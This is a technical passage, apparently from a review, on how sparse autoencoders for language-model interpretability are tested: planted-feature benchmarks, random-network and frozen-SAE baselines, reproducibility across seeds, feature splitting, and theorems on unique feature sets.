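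Tests against labelled concepts cannot credit an SAE for a concept that nobody labelled. Karvonen and colleagues say the same of their own measures. Even if each of the 113 probing tasks had its own best latent, the tasks would examine less than 0.2% of an SAE with 65,000 latents. In the network trained on Othello, a latent for "my" stones would have scored poorly against labels for black and white stones, although it would have captured the concept the network uses. A low score against labels is therefore weak evidence that a latent is meaningless. Labels also cover least well the unfamiliar concepts for which people most want an SAE. *Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence* (2026) treats the need for labels as the main limitation of scores like the one for separability and proposes a score that doesn't use them.

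A different response is to use the labels in training. El Harzli, Wallner and colleagues (2026), in *Supervised sparse auto-encoders for interpretable and compositional representations*, listed concepts in advance, such as blond hair, a boat and a coffee cup. They reserved ten numbers in the code for each concept and fixed them at zero unless the prompt contained it. From about 1,500 prompts for the image generator Stable Diffusion 3.5, they learned the numbers not fixed at zero and a decoder that turns the code back into the generator's representation of the prompt. Swapping the numbers for brown hair with those for blond hair changed the hair colour in every one of the more than 50 images they inspected, including images of combinations that were missing from the training prompts. Other parts of the picture sometimes changed too. This method gives each part of the code a known meaning,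 but it cannot discover concepts that the researchers did not list.

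## Tests with a known answer: artificial data and random networks

Nobody has a list of the features in a real language model, so when an SAE scores badly against human labels, either the SAE or the labels may be wrong. Researchers can avoid this problem in two ways. They can build artificial hidden states from directions they chose, train an SAE on them and check whether its latents point along those directions. They can also remove most of what there is to learn, by giving the language model random weights or by fixing part of the SAE at random values, and measure how far the usual scores fall.

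### Planted features

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues used both approaches in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*. For the planted test, they drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space. Each artificial hidden state was a sum of about 20 of these directions, with random strengths. The SAEs had 3,200 latents and an L0 of 20, so both settings matched the data, which nobody can arrange for a real model. A planted feature counted as recovered if its cosine similarity with some latent's decoder direction was above 0.8.

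In the simpler version, every feature was present in 0.625% of the states. A TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of the features. BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs recovered almost none (3 out of 3,200 for BatchTopK), although they explained about 67% of the variance. In the second version, some features were present in 6% of states and others in only one in 300,000, which is closer to the long tail of rare latents in real SAEs. All four designs explained 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the features and the others 7–9%.

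Almost all the recovered features were among the most frequent, in line with a theorem about which features SAEs recover first. The SAEs would therefore score higher if we counted firings instead of features. In this data, the most frequent 8% of features account for about 55% of all firings, and the most frequent 43% for about 99%, so TopK mainly missed features that hardly ever occur. These misses still matter to someone looking for a rare concept, and explained variance doesn't reveal them, since it was the same for an SAE that recovered 43% of the features and one that recovered 7%.

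The test also packs 3,200 features into 100 dimensions, where two random directions typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.1 in absolute value. Suppose 20 features are present at strength 1 and an encoder measures every feature by projecting the state onto its direction. The overlaps add noise with a standard deviation of about √20 × 0.1 ≈ 0.45. About 40 of the 3,180 absent features would then read above 1, compared with about 10 of the 20 present ones, so the encoder would struggle even if all its directions were right. In Gemma-2-2B, whose hidden states have 2,304 dimensions, the typical overlap between random directions is only 0.02, and 20 active features would produce noise of about 0.09. But a real model may have far more features, and more of them active at once, so it is unclear which noise level is more realistic.

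SAEs do well on easier versions of the test. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025), Heap, Lawson and colleagues repeated Conjecture's early experiment with 512 features in 256 dimensions and about five features active at a time. With a suitable sparsity penalty and enough latents, a standard SAE recovered the planted directions almost perfectly.

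Korznikov and colleagues suggest that TopK did best because its strict limit on active latents leaves less room for alternative solutions. They found no such advantage on real models. There, the gap between SAEs with random parts and fully trained SAEs was about the same for TopK as for the other designs.

### The wrong number of active latents

For a real model, researchers have to choose the L0 without knowing how many features are active. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) tested the effect of a wrong choice. Their artificial data had 50 features at right angles to each other in 100 dimensions, with 11 active on average and some features more likely than others to occur together. A BatchTopK SAE with an L0 of 11 learned all the features exactly. With an L0 of 18, many latents were still correct, but others mixed features. With an L0 of 5, every latent mixed features.

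Each latent mixed in a little of the features that often occur with its own, and a negative amount of those that rarely do. If an SAE trained on a language model did the same, its latent for French poetry might include a small negative amount of Harry Potter, because the two seldom appear together. The texts that activate the latent most strongly could still all be about French poetry, so a reader might not notice the mixing.

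These mixtures arise because they reduce the reconstruction error. If 11 features are present and only five latents can fire, each latent can reduce the error by also adding a best estimate of the features that have no active latent. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso built an SAE with the correct directions and limited it to an L0 of 5. Its squared error was 4.88, compared with 2.73 for the trained SAE with the wrong directions. In a smaller test with a true L0 of 2, they started the SAE at the correct solution but set its L0 to 1.8, and training moved it away.

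This undermines the usual way of comparing SAE designs, which is to plot reconstruction error against L0 and prefer the design with the lower error. If the L0 is too low, someone using this method would choose an SAE whose latents are all mixtures over a perfect one.

Since the true L0 of a language model is unknown, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso propose estimating it indirectly. They average the absolute cosine similarity over all pairs of decoder directions, because latents that mix in the same features point in more similar directions. In the artificial data, this average was lowest at the true L0. In SAEs with 32,768 latents for Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B, it rose sharply when the L0 fell much below 200. Sparse probing also worked best at an L0 of about 200.

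Many released SAEs, including those in Qwen-Scope and Gemma Scope 2, are sparser than that. If the estimate of 200 applies to them, their latents mix features more than they need to. The evidence for this estimate is only suggestive. For one Gemma layer, the average was nearly flat over a wide range of L0, so it was better at ruling out very low values than at identifying the best one. A higher L0 also makes the output harder to interpret, because a reader would have to make sense of 200 latents for a single word.

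### Too few latents

An SAE can also mix features because it has too few latents in total. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Feature Hedging*, call this hedging and analyse it in an SAE with one latent. Suppose a network has two features at right angles, w for bodies of water and d for the Danube, and d appears only when w does. The hidden state is w in 30% of cases, w + d in 10% and zero in the rest.

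1. If the latent points along w, it reconstructs w perfectly but misses d in 10% of cases. The average squared error is 0.1.
2. If it is tilted by an angle θ towards d, the error is sin²θ for the state w and 1 − sin 2θ for the state w + d.
3. The average error is then 0.3 sin²θ + 0.1(1 − sin 2θ). This is lowest at θ ≈ 17°, where it is about 0.07.

The best single latent is therefore 0.96w + 0.29d, a mixture that reduces the error by 30%. Limiting the number of active latents would not prevent this, because the mixed latent fires on exactly the same states as a latent for w alone. If the two features occur independently, the latent learns w alone.

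Hedging resembles absorption, but it comes from the reconstruction error rather than the pressure towards sparsity, and it increases as an SAE gets narrower rather than wider. Changing the width therefore reduces one but increases the other. This trade-off also applies to Matryoshka SAEs, because their small nested sets are in effect narrow SAEs, which hedge more.

To look for hedging in real models, Chanin and colleagues took trained SAEs for Gemma-2-2B, added 64 latents to each and continued training. If an old latent contains part of a feature that now gets its own latent, the old latent's direction should shift along the new one's. They measured these shifts and subtracted the shifts along 64 random directions. The effect was largest in SAEs with 4,096 latents or fewer, but it was still present at 65,536, the largest size they tested. This fits the theory, although the method doesn't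 measure how many latents are mixed badly enough to mislead a reader.

### A larger artificial benchmark

Real features are neither independent nor equally common, and most tests with planted features are much smaller than a language model. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) therefore has 16,384 planted features in 768 dimensions. Two thirds of them form hierarchies, such as "animal", "dog" and "golden retriever", and a state can't contain two features directly under the same parent, such as "dog" and "bird". Some features are correlated, a few are common and most are rare. About 34 are active at a time.

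The SAEs had only 4,096 latents, on the assumption that real SAEs also have fewer latents than the model has features. F1 scores measured how well each latent's firing matched the presence of the planted feature closest to it in direction. Matryoshka SAEs did best, with an average F1 of about 0.88, while logistic regression trained with labels on the same data reached 0.974. A higher L0 raised recall and lowered precision, as it does in SAEs trained on real models.

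The planted features are all directions, so curved features can't explain the gap. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso conclude that the problem lies in the SAEs and their training rather than in the linear representation hypothesis. That seems right for this data, though part of the gap must come from their deliberate choice to give the SAEs too few latents to recover every feature. They consider this limit part of the task, since a good method should recover clean features even when it can't recover all of them.

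The benchmark also includes a design called Matching Pursuit, which chooses latents one at a time and subtracts each one's contribution before choosing the next. It reconstructed the data best but recovered the features poorly. With the same number of features in fewer dimensions, its explained variance rose while its recovery fell, because it reduced the error by using accidental overlaps between directions.

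The planted tests can be compared by how crowded they are:

| Test | Features | Dimensions | Features per dimension | Active at once | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Sparse but Wrong* | 50 | 100 | 0.5 | 11 | All recovered at the right L0 |
| Heap and colleagues | 512 | 256 | 2 | 5 | Nearly all recovered at the right penalty |
| *SynthSAEBench* | 16,384 | 768 | 21 | 34 | Best average F1 about 0.88 |
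| *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, long-tailed version | 3,200 | 100 | 32 | 20 | 43% recovered by TopK, 7–9% by others |

SAEs reliably recover features planted in artificial data when the hidden states have plenty of room for them, but recovery gets worse as the hidden states become more crowded. We don't know how crowded a language model's hidden states are, so we can't use these results to estimate what share of its features an SAE finds.

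Tests on artificial data are a poor basis for choosing an SAE design. When Korznikov and colleagues trained SAEs on the SynthSAEBench data, TopK recovered the features best and Matryoshka worst. In the benchmark's original experiments, Matryoshka came first, but TopK was not included. The two teams also used different training settings and different measures of recovery. They agree only that an SAE can explain most of the variance without recovering the features.

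Chanin and Garriga-Alonso acknowledge that real networks may have properties that nobody has thought to include in artificial data. They see the benchmark as a minimum requirement, because a design that fails when every feature is a direction is unlikely to succeed on a language model. This standard is reasonable if the artificial data is no harder than real data, but the noise calculation shows that very crowded artificial data could be harder.

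### Chess and Othello

Before these benchmarks, researchers had tried board games as a compromise between artificial data and language. For *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024) trained more than 500 SAEs on a small transformer that predicts chess moves, and as many on one that predicts Othello moves. The transformers' only input is lists of moves, but earlier probes had shown that their hidden states represent the board. A program can work out whether there is a knight on f3 at any point in a game. Even a simple concept is harder to check in language. Karvonen's post *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders with Board Game Models* gives the example of a search for the names of chemical elements, which would also match "lead" used as a verb.

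Karvonen and colleagues checked 768 properties for chess, one for each of 12 kinds of piece on each of 64 squares, and 128 for Othello. They also used a list of strategic properties, such as whether a piece is pinned. They scored the SAEs in two ways:

- Coverage finds the latent that best detects each property and averages the F1 scores.
- Board reconstruction first finds every latent that is at least 95% precise for some property. It then predicts the board from whichever of these latents are active, and compares the prediction with the real position.

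Suppose a latent fires only when there is a knight on f3 and a bishop on c4. It misses most positions with a knight on f3, so it adds little to coverage. But both pieces are present whenever it fires, so it helps to reconstruct the board. A latent that represents a common configuration rather than a single piece can therefore raise the second score.

Some latents were general, such as one that fired when a rook threatened a queen, regardless of where the two pieces stood. Many others responded only to surface properties, such as particular tokens in the list of moves. Karvonen and colleagues note that both scores depend on what researchers thought to include. A later thesis, *Interpreting Othello-Playing Transformers via Sparse Dictionary Learning*, tested whether a decision tree built from handwritten properties could predict each latent, which allowed a latent to match a combination of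 properties.

Board games may also be a poor model of language because a chess position has many pieces on the board at once, whereas most concepts are absent from most sentences. *Dictionary Learning Improves Patch-Free Circuit Discovery in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) reports that far more latents are active at once in an Othello model than in language models, and that the number grows as the game goes on. SAEs are designed for data in which few features are present at a time, so they could do worse on board games than on text, or need different settings.

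### Networks with random weights

The chess study included a comparison with a transformer whose weights were random, and its SAEs extracted much less meaningful structure. Bricken and colleagues likewise found that interpretability scores clearly separated a trained one-layer language model from a random one. Heap and colleagues got a different result with larger language models. (Their paper first appeared as *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*.)

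They trained TopK SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on three random versions of each. The first had the model's weights from before training. The second replaced all the trained weights with random numbers that had the same mean and variance. The third did the same but kept the trained embeddings, the starting list of numbers for each token. For each SAE, a language model described 100 latents, and the team used the fuzzing test to measure how well the descriptions predicted where the latents fire.

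They also needed a control in which the scores should fail, so they kept the trained weights but replaced each token's starting list of numbers with fresh random noise every time the token appeared. The word "river" then started from different numbers each time, so the model received no usable information about the text.

The control scored close to guessing. The random versions scored much closer to the trained model than to the control, and in the 6.9-billion-parameter model their scores overlapped with the trained model's. In the smallest models, the random versions scored lower, which may explain why Bricken and colleagues saw a clear difference in a single-layer model. Training the SAEs on a billion tokens instead of 100 million gave similar results for the models the team checked.

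The latents themselves differed. Heap and colleagues took the passages that activate a latent most strongly and measured how its total activation is spread over different tokens. Their measure was entropy, the sum of −p ln p over all tokens, where p is the share of the activation that falls on a given token. The entropy is 0 for a latent that fires only on "river", and ln 4, or about 1.39, for one that fires equally on "river", "lake", "sea" and "pond".

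In trained models, the average entropy rose from layer to layer, as we would expect if later layers represent more abstract properties. It stayed low in random models, so most of their latents responded to one token or a few. One of these latents fired on "Christian" both in Hans Christian Andersen's name and in a passage about Christian leaders. A latent in a trained model instead fired on passages about economic development.

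Entropy alone does not measure abstraction. The noise control had the highest entropy because its latents fired on unrelated tokens. A latent that fires on "bank" only in its financial sense would have an entropy of zero, even though it depends on context. Entropy is more informative together with the interpretability score. In random models, the latents that fired on many tokens were generally hard to describe. Only trained models had a group of latents that fired on many tokens and still fitted their descriptions well.

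It isn't surprising that single-token latents survive in a random network, because each occurrence of "river" starts with the same list of numbers, and the hidden state is a running total that still includes it at later layers. Heap and colleagues argue more generally that multiplying by a matrix preserves sparse structure. If a state x is a sum of a few directions, x = Dz, where z lists their strengths, then multiplying it by any matrix W gives Wx = (WD)z, which changes the directions but not the strengths. In simple experiments, random networks also seemed to add sparse structure, even when their input was pure noise. The team leaves open which effect matters more in transformers.

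SAEs trained on random networks recover real regularities in text that the network passes along, so a name like "the word 'small'" can accurately describe one of their latents. This supports the view that the latents are coherent, but it weakens the evidence that the language model learned the concepts they stand for. In chess, a network has to compute the position of each piece from the whole list of moves, so one that only passes its input along gives an SAE much less to find.

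### SAEs with random parts

A different control is to keep the trained language model and make part of the SAE random. Korznikov and colleagues did this with three baselines:

- The frozen decoder has random directions that never change. Training adjusts only the encoder, and so when each latent fires.
- The frozen encoder has random encoder rows. Training adjusts the thresholds and the decoder, so each latent's firing depends on a random projection of the hidden state.
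- The soft-frozen decoder starts with random directions, and training may change each one only as long as its cosine similarity with the starting direction stays at or above 0.8.

The paper's headline comparison is striking. The baselines scored 0.87 on interpretability against 0.90 for fully trained SAEs, 0.69 against 0.72 on sparse probing with one latent, and 0.73 against 0.72 on editing facts with the RAVEL test. But these figures use the best baseline for each measure. The separate results for BatchTopK SAEs on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, with an L0 of 160, are less even:

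| SAE | Explained variance | Sparse probing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

The soft-frozen decoder matched the trained SAE on editing and came within 0.02 of it on interpretability, but it is the least random of the three. A cosine similarity of 0.8 with its random starting direction lets a latent's direction turn by 37 degrees. The new direction can be 0.8 times the starting one plus 0.6 times any direction at right angles to it, so the latent can reach a cosine similarity of about 0.6 with a feature it started out unrelated to. That is about thirty times the 0.02 typical of a random direction in 2,304 dimensions.

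Korznikov and colleagues calculate that a given feature has practically no chance of lying within the permitted range of any latent, even with 73,728 latents. The directions therefore can't line up closely with the features, though a similarity of 0.6 may be enough to edit a fact. In a stricter version with a similarity limit of 0.95, which lets each direction turn by up to 18 degrees, explained variance fell to 0.691 while the editing score fell only to 0.681. This suggests that good editing scores don't require accurate directions.

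Freezing the decoder is also a weak test of the interpretability and probing scores, because both depend on when a latent fires, not on its direction, and the encoder can still learn in both decoder baselines. The frozen encoder is a more relevant test for these scores, and it did clearly worse. Only about 30% of its latents had an interpretability score above 0.7, where guessing gives 0.5. Its probing score was 0.14 above guessing, compared with 0.22 for the trained SAE. Even so, some latents with random encoder rows have a clear description.

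The editing scores need a similar correction because RAVEL averages the success rates for changing the intended fact and for leaving other facts alone. An edit that did nothing would score about (0 + 1)/2 = 0.5, so the frozen decoder's 0.554 is close to the score for no edit at all. On a later layer of Gemma-2-2B and on Llama-3-8B, the fully trained SAEs scored only 0.51 to 0.53 and the baselines 0.48 to 0.52, so there were hardly any successful edits to compare.

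Across all models and baselines, with three runs of each, trained SAEs were significantly better in 30 of 30 comparisons on explained variance, 21 of 30 on probing and 20 of 30 on editing. Training seems to add less to these scores than their absolute values suggest, but given these differences, it is too strong to say that random baselines "match" trained SAEs.

### Weak scores or weak latents

The frozen-baseline results could mean that trained latents are poor or that the scores are too crude to show how good they are. Korznikov and colleagues describe their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not as a verdict on the method. Chanin's audit of SAEBench provides some support for this view. On the SynthSAEBench data, a probe given 16 latents detected single planted features with over 99% accuracy in almost every trained SAE, but the average cosine similarity between the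 SAEs' directions and the planted ones ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. Two SAEs with the same probing score could therefore differ considerably in how closely their directions matched the planted ones.

Chanin also compared four versions of a Matryoshka SAE on Gemma-2-2B. Only seven of 34 measures could distinguish them with confidence, and four of those measured reconstruction. A trained and a frozen SAE could therefore score similarly even if their latents differ greatly.

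This defence also weakens much of the evidence that latents are coherent, because that evidence comes from the same scores. If a score of 0.90 for a trained SAE is compatible with both good and mediocre latents, it is only weak evidence that the latents are good. The defence doesn't apply to the planted tests, which compare the learned directions directly with the true ones.

Randomised controls can make the existing scores more informative. Heap and colleagues recommend routine comparisons with random networks. Korznikov and colleagues want anyone who proposes a new SAE design to train the three frozen versions on the same data and report the difference on each measure. At their scale, training each extra SAE took about 12 hours on a single graphics processor.

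## Theorems and repeated training: whether there is one right set of concepts

If hidden states have one correct decomposition into concepts, SAEs trained from different random weights should end up with the same latents. Researchers have tested this by comparing separately trained SAEs. They have also tried to prove what conditions hidden states must meet to have only one decomposition.

### Latents that depend on the random seed

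Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, compared TopK SAEs that received the same hidden states in the same order. The SAEs differed only in their random seed, which sets the starting weights. Latents have no fixed order, so latent 12 in one SAE doesn't correspond to latent 12 in another. Paulo and Belrose therefore used an algorithm that matches the latents of two SAEs one-to-one to maximize the average cosine similarity between partners. They ran it once on the encoder rows and once on the decoder directions, and counted a latent as shared if it had the same partner both times, with a similarity of at least 0.7 each time.

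Two SAEs with 32,768 latents for an MLP in Pythia-160M shared 42% of their latents. Two SAEs with 131,000 latents for an MLP in Llama 3 8B shared only 30%. As more SAEs were trained, the share of latents with a counterpart in another SAE rose slowly. Among nine SAEs for the Pythia MLP, about 35% of the latents in any one still had no counterpart in the other eight.

Some of the unshared latents are interpretable. One SAE had a latent for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.87 on detection. The latent matched to it in the other SAE had a cosine similarity of only 0.10 and fired on characters inside longer words. Latents that appeared with more seeds had better scores on average, but a person who reads only one SAE will miss some concepts that appear with another seed.

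Overlap between seeds fell when Paulo and Belrose added latents or let more of them fire at once, and it rose with longer training. ReLU and Gated SAEs, which penalise strength, overlapped more than TopK SAEs. One reason may be that the penalty favours one of several solutions that TopK ranks equally, such as the two exact ways of writing the state (1.2, 1.6). Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind that every SAE in the first Gemma Scope release started from the same seed, so comparisons within that release may show more agreement than independent training would produce.

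In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK SAEs on one layer of GPT-2, each with 16,384 latents and 64 active at a time. For each latent in one SAE, they counted how many of the other 95 SAEs contained a latent with a decoder similarity of at least 0.7. On average, a latent had a match in about 75% of them. Many latents reappeared in nearly every run, a smaller group reappeared in almost none, and few fell in between.

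The unstable latents fired on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for the stable ones, and responded more often to spelling than to meaning. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of their descriptions, compared with 11% for stable latents. Gerasimov and colleagues removed latents from the reconstruction, taking out four unstable ones for every stable one because unstable latents fire less often. Removing the unstable latents still did much less damage to both the reconstruction and the language model's predictions. Instability is therefore less of a concern for someone who wants the gist of a hidden state than for someone looking for a rare concept.

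More training data also makes latents more reproducible. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared SAEs trained on less data with a reference BatchTopK SAE for Gemma-2-2B, trained on 500 million tokens. An SAE trained on 5 million tokens strictly matched 2% of the reference's latents, and one trained on 50 million matched 29%. Yet the SAE trained on 5 million tokens was close to the reference on loss recovered and sparse probing. Good scores on these measures are therefore not evidence that the latents would stay the same with more training data.

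Ghosh and colleagues also proved that two SAEs trained on different amounts of data converge to the same latents under four conditions: both have the same training objective, there is enough data for the average loss to settle, training finds the best solution, and all the best solutions contain the same latents. The seed experiments cast doubt on the last condition.

### Splitting, stitching and meta-SAEs

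The number of latents also affects which concepts an SAE finds. Bricken and colleagues saw a latent for base64, a way of encoding files as text, split into three in a larger SAE: one for letters, one for digits and one for encoded ASCII text. Splitting alone could mean that larger SAEs describe the same content in finer detail. It could also hide the fact that smaller SAEs miss some content altogether.

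In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) devised a way to tell these cases apart. They call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic (its units can't be divided further). To test completeness, they trained eight SAEs with 768 to 98,304 latents on one layer of GPT-2 Small, then moved latents from larger SAEs into smaller ones, which they call stitching. If adding a latent lowers the smaller SAE's reconstruction error, the latent adds information the smaller SAE lacked. If the error rises, the smaller SAE already had that information and the added latent duplicates it.

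Latents added from a larger SAE to a smaller one tended to help when their decoder similarity to every latent in the smaller SAE was below 0.7. By this rule, 657 of the 1,536 latents in one SAE were new compared with an SAE half its size. One of them fired on "make sure", and the nearest latents in the smaller SAE had a similarity of only about 0.3. The smaller SAE was incomplete, since its average squared error was 3.29 where this latent fired and 2.70 elsewhere, compared with 2.52 and 2.23 for the larger SAE.

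The other latents could take the place of similar ones in the smaller SAE, but some resembled several of the smaller SAE's latents at once. Leask and colleagues explain this with coloured shapes. Suppose a network represents three colours and three shapes. An SAE with six latents can have one for each colour and one for each shape, so it needs two active latents to represent a blue square. An SAE with nine latents can have one for every combination, so it needs only one. Sparsity favours the second SAE, although its latents are less basic.

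To look for such combinations, they trained a second SAE on the decoder directions of the first. This meta-SAE treats each direction as a hidden state and rewrites it as a sum of a few meta-latents. The meta-SAE for a GPT-2 SAE with 49,152 latents had 2,304 meta-latents, about four of which were active for each latent. It split a latent for Albert Einstein into parts that included science, famous people, Germany and words starting with E. It split a latent for the Android operating system into mobile phones, operating systems and Californian cities. Given only the descriptions of a latent's parts, GPT-4o-mini picked the right latent out of five options 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. The meta-latents also resembled the latents of ordinary SAEs of about the same size.

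This is good evidence that many latents have related parts, but weaker evidence that they are nothing more than those parts. The meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the decoder directions. Max Planck was also a famous German scientist, so whatever distinguishes Einstein from Planck may be in the 45% it left unexplained.

Leask and colleagues conclude that no single size of sparse autoencoder gives a unique and complete list of basic concepts, and they advise choosing the size to suit the task. They leave open whether such a list exists and whether another method could find it.

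### The case for atomic features

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, argue that one right set of features may exist even though SAEs disagree. They start from a postulate:

f(x) = Az(x).

Here f(x) is the vector that a language model computes for a text x. The matrix A has M columns, one direction per feature, and z(x) lists the features' strengths. The strengths can't be negative, and at most K are above zero for any text.

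The directions must also be spread out enough that no combination of up to 2K of them nearly cancels out. Formally, ‖Av‖ ≥ γ‖v‖ for some fixed γ above zero and every list v with at most 2K nonzero entries. This ensures that each vector has only one code with at most K active features. If two such codes gave the same vector, their difference would have at most 2K nonzero entries, and A would map it to zero. By the inequality, the difference must then be zero, so the two codes are the same.

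The first theorem shows that this dictionary is hard to replace. It assumes that every combination of K features occurs and that their strengths vary freely. Under these assumptions, any other well-spread dictionary that describes every vector exactly must allow at least K active directions per text. If it has fewer than M directions in total, it must use at least 2K of them for some texts. With a million features and K = 40, a dictionary with one direction fewer would need at least 80 active directions for some texts.

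Peng and colleagues illustrate the idea with a person who sees a tree by a sidewalk from the window every day. The person could save a word by calling the scene a "sidewalktree", but would then need another word, "nosidewalk", to describe a tree on its own as a "nosidewalk sidewalktree". The vocabulary would still have two words, and a lone tree would take two words to describe instead of one.

Nine combined latents, such as one for blue squares, can describe every coloured shape with one active latent instead of two, but they are exact only if colour and shape always occur in the same proportion. A single direction can't represent both a strongly blue, weakly square object and a weakly blue, strongly square one. The theorem assumes that strengths vary in this way, so the blue square example doesn't contradict it. Whether the theorem applies to a real network depends partly on how freely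 the strengths of concepts vary in that network.

Real SAEs have too few latents for an exact description, so Peng and colleagues proved a second theorem, the recovery principle. It concerns a dictionary of m directions whose error is within a constant factor of the lowest possible. Such a dictionary recovers every feature that occurs often enough compared with the features that don't fit:

p_i ≥ C × (p_(m+1) + p_(m+2) + … + p_M).

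The features are numbered from most to least frequent, p_i is the share of texts that contain feature i, and C is a constant. As m grows, the sum on the right shrinks and more features pass the test, starting with the most common. The theorem assumes that the dictionary has the right K and that each text contains exactly K features. It also assumes that the strengths are reasonably spread out and that no feature always appears with a particular other feature.

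The guarantee is weak. If frequencies fall with the square of the rank, the guaranteed number of features grows only with the square root of the number of latents, m, so a hundred times as many latents raises it only tenfold. In simulations, Peng and colleagues recovered far more features than the guaranteed number.

Their third theorem extends recovery to hierarchies, which the second excludes. Suppose the features are "pet", "dog" and "cat". An SAE with only one latent for them learns a mixture dominated by "pet", and that latent fires for every pet. With two latents, it learns "pet plus dog" and "pet plus cat", and no latent fires for pets in general. With three, it can learn all the features separately. If this is right, splitting disappears once an SAE is large enough. The proofs of these theorems have computer-checked versions in Lean.

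### Tests on text embeddings

Peng and colleagues tested the theory on two embedding models, gemini-embedding-2 and llama-embed-nemotron-8b. An embedding model turns a whole text into one vector, mainly so that a computer can search for and compare texts. They trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents on 90 million texts and used a similarity of 0.7 as the threshold for a match.

If SAEs recover the most common features first, the latents of a small SAE should reappear in larger ones. In SAEs with 4,096 latents, 73% of the latents for the Gemini model and 69% for Nemotron had a match at every larger size up to 131,072, far more than chance would produce.

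SAEs trained on different texts should also share features that are common in both. Peng and colleagues compared SAEs with 16,384 latents trained on different collections, such as texts with and without Wikipedia material, and found matches for between 26% and 59% of the latents. At most 15% of principal components matched, with a median of 1%. Principal components are a weak baseline, because they must be perpendicular to each other and they follow whatever varies most in a particular collection. The overlap between SAEs is still substantial, but in many pairs more than half of the latents had no match.

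The hierarchy experiments used prefixes of words, places and biological species. Average recovery at every level was best at the two largest autoencoder sizes. Some broad latents disappeared and came back as the autoencoder grew, as the theory implies. For example, the latent for the prefix "a" fired on 96% of the items beginning with "ab" when the autoencoder had 512 latents, 24% when it had 2,048 and 95% when it had 131,072.

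The largest SAEs also had more active latents than the smaller ones (128 compared with 32). When Peng and colleagues gave the smaller SAEs as many active latents as the largest, the dip disappeared. An overly tight limit on active latents may therefore cause more splitting than a shortage of latents. This fits Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's finding that SAEs mix features when too few latents are active.

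These results are encouraging for the theory, but they come from one vector per text. A token's hidden state must also carry what later layers need to predict the next token, including details of spelling and grammar that matter little for comparing whole texts. Peng and colleagues suggest hidden states as a natural next test of the theory. Until someone runs that test, the 70% persistence in embeddings is not a reason to discount the 30% overlap in Llama 3 8B.

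### Why the right set may be out of reach

A theorem in *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) looks far less hopeful. It covers a simplified SAE with no bias and a decoder that mirrors its encoder, and it assumes that features sharing dimensions lie in opposite pairs or regular polygons, as in the small networks of Elhage and colleagues. Under these assumptions, the true directions are an optimal solution, but the SAE can still get the features' strengths wrong.

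In one of their examples, three features have strengths 0.5, 1.0 and 0.8, and the last two point in opposite directions. The hidden state keeps only the difference between those two, 0.2, so the SAE returns 0.5, 0.2 and 0. The strongest feature now looks weaker than the first, and the third looks absent. In a second example, three features lie 120 degrees apart with strengths 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3, and the SAE returns 0.3, 0 and 0.

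Cui and colleagues proved full recovery only in the limit of extreme sparsity, where two or more features are almost never present at once. They then tested SAEs on artificial data with 200 features in 20 dimensions. Fewer true features activated each latent as the features became rarer, which agrees with the theory.

This is consistent with Peng and colleagues' theory, because the two theories assume different arrangements of features. Features in opposite directions cancel completely when they are equally strong, but the requirement that directions be well spread rules out opposite directions. In Cui and colleagues' examples, the information is already missing from the hidden state. Strengths of 1.0 and 0.8 in opposite directions produce the same hidden state as strengths of 0.2 and 0, so no method could tell from that state alone which pair produced it. How often a language model's features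 cancel in this way is an open empirical question.

Barez and colleagues think strong overlap between directions is probably unavoidable in language models. They describe work that fine-tunes the language model together with its SAE and keeps the decoder directions perpendicular, so that each hidden state has only one code. This makes the translation more definite, but partly by changing the network that people wanted to understand.

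Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, define an SAE as identifiable if independent training runs on unlimited data yield nearly the same directions and nearly the same codes, apart from order and sign. They prove that learning the same directions doesn't guarantee the same codes. For example, two encoders with the same three directions can write the earlier state (1.2, 1.6) in different ways. Both are exact, but a reader would see different concepts for the same word.

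Nelson and colleagues also prove that codes become nearly unique when the reconstruction is good, the data cover the possible states densely, concepts occur in varied combinations, and the directions that are active together are distinct enough. Verifying the last condition normally requires checking every possible combination of latents, which is impractical for a large dictionary, so they check only the combinations that occur in the data.

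Their modified SAE allows negative strengths, so a single latent can cover both a direction and its opposite. Ordinary SAEs often learn a separate latent for each. The modified SAE reconstructed hidden states better than a standard TopK SAE and was more stable across runs.

### Concepts that are not single directions

Most of these theorems treat each concept as a direction. *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) found that an SAE's design affects what shape a concept must have for one latent to pick it out.

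A ReLU or JumpReLU latent compares a weighted sum with a threshold, so it fires for every state on one side of a flat boundary. Suppose a network represents cold, warm and hot as three points along a straight line. A single flat boundary can separate hot or cold from the other two points, but it cannot separate warm from both. TopK latents compete with each other, so their boundaries are more flexible, but their fixed k only suits concepts that all need the same number of dimensions.

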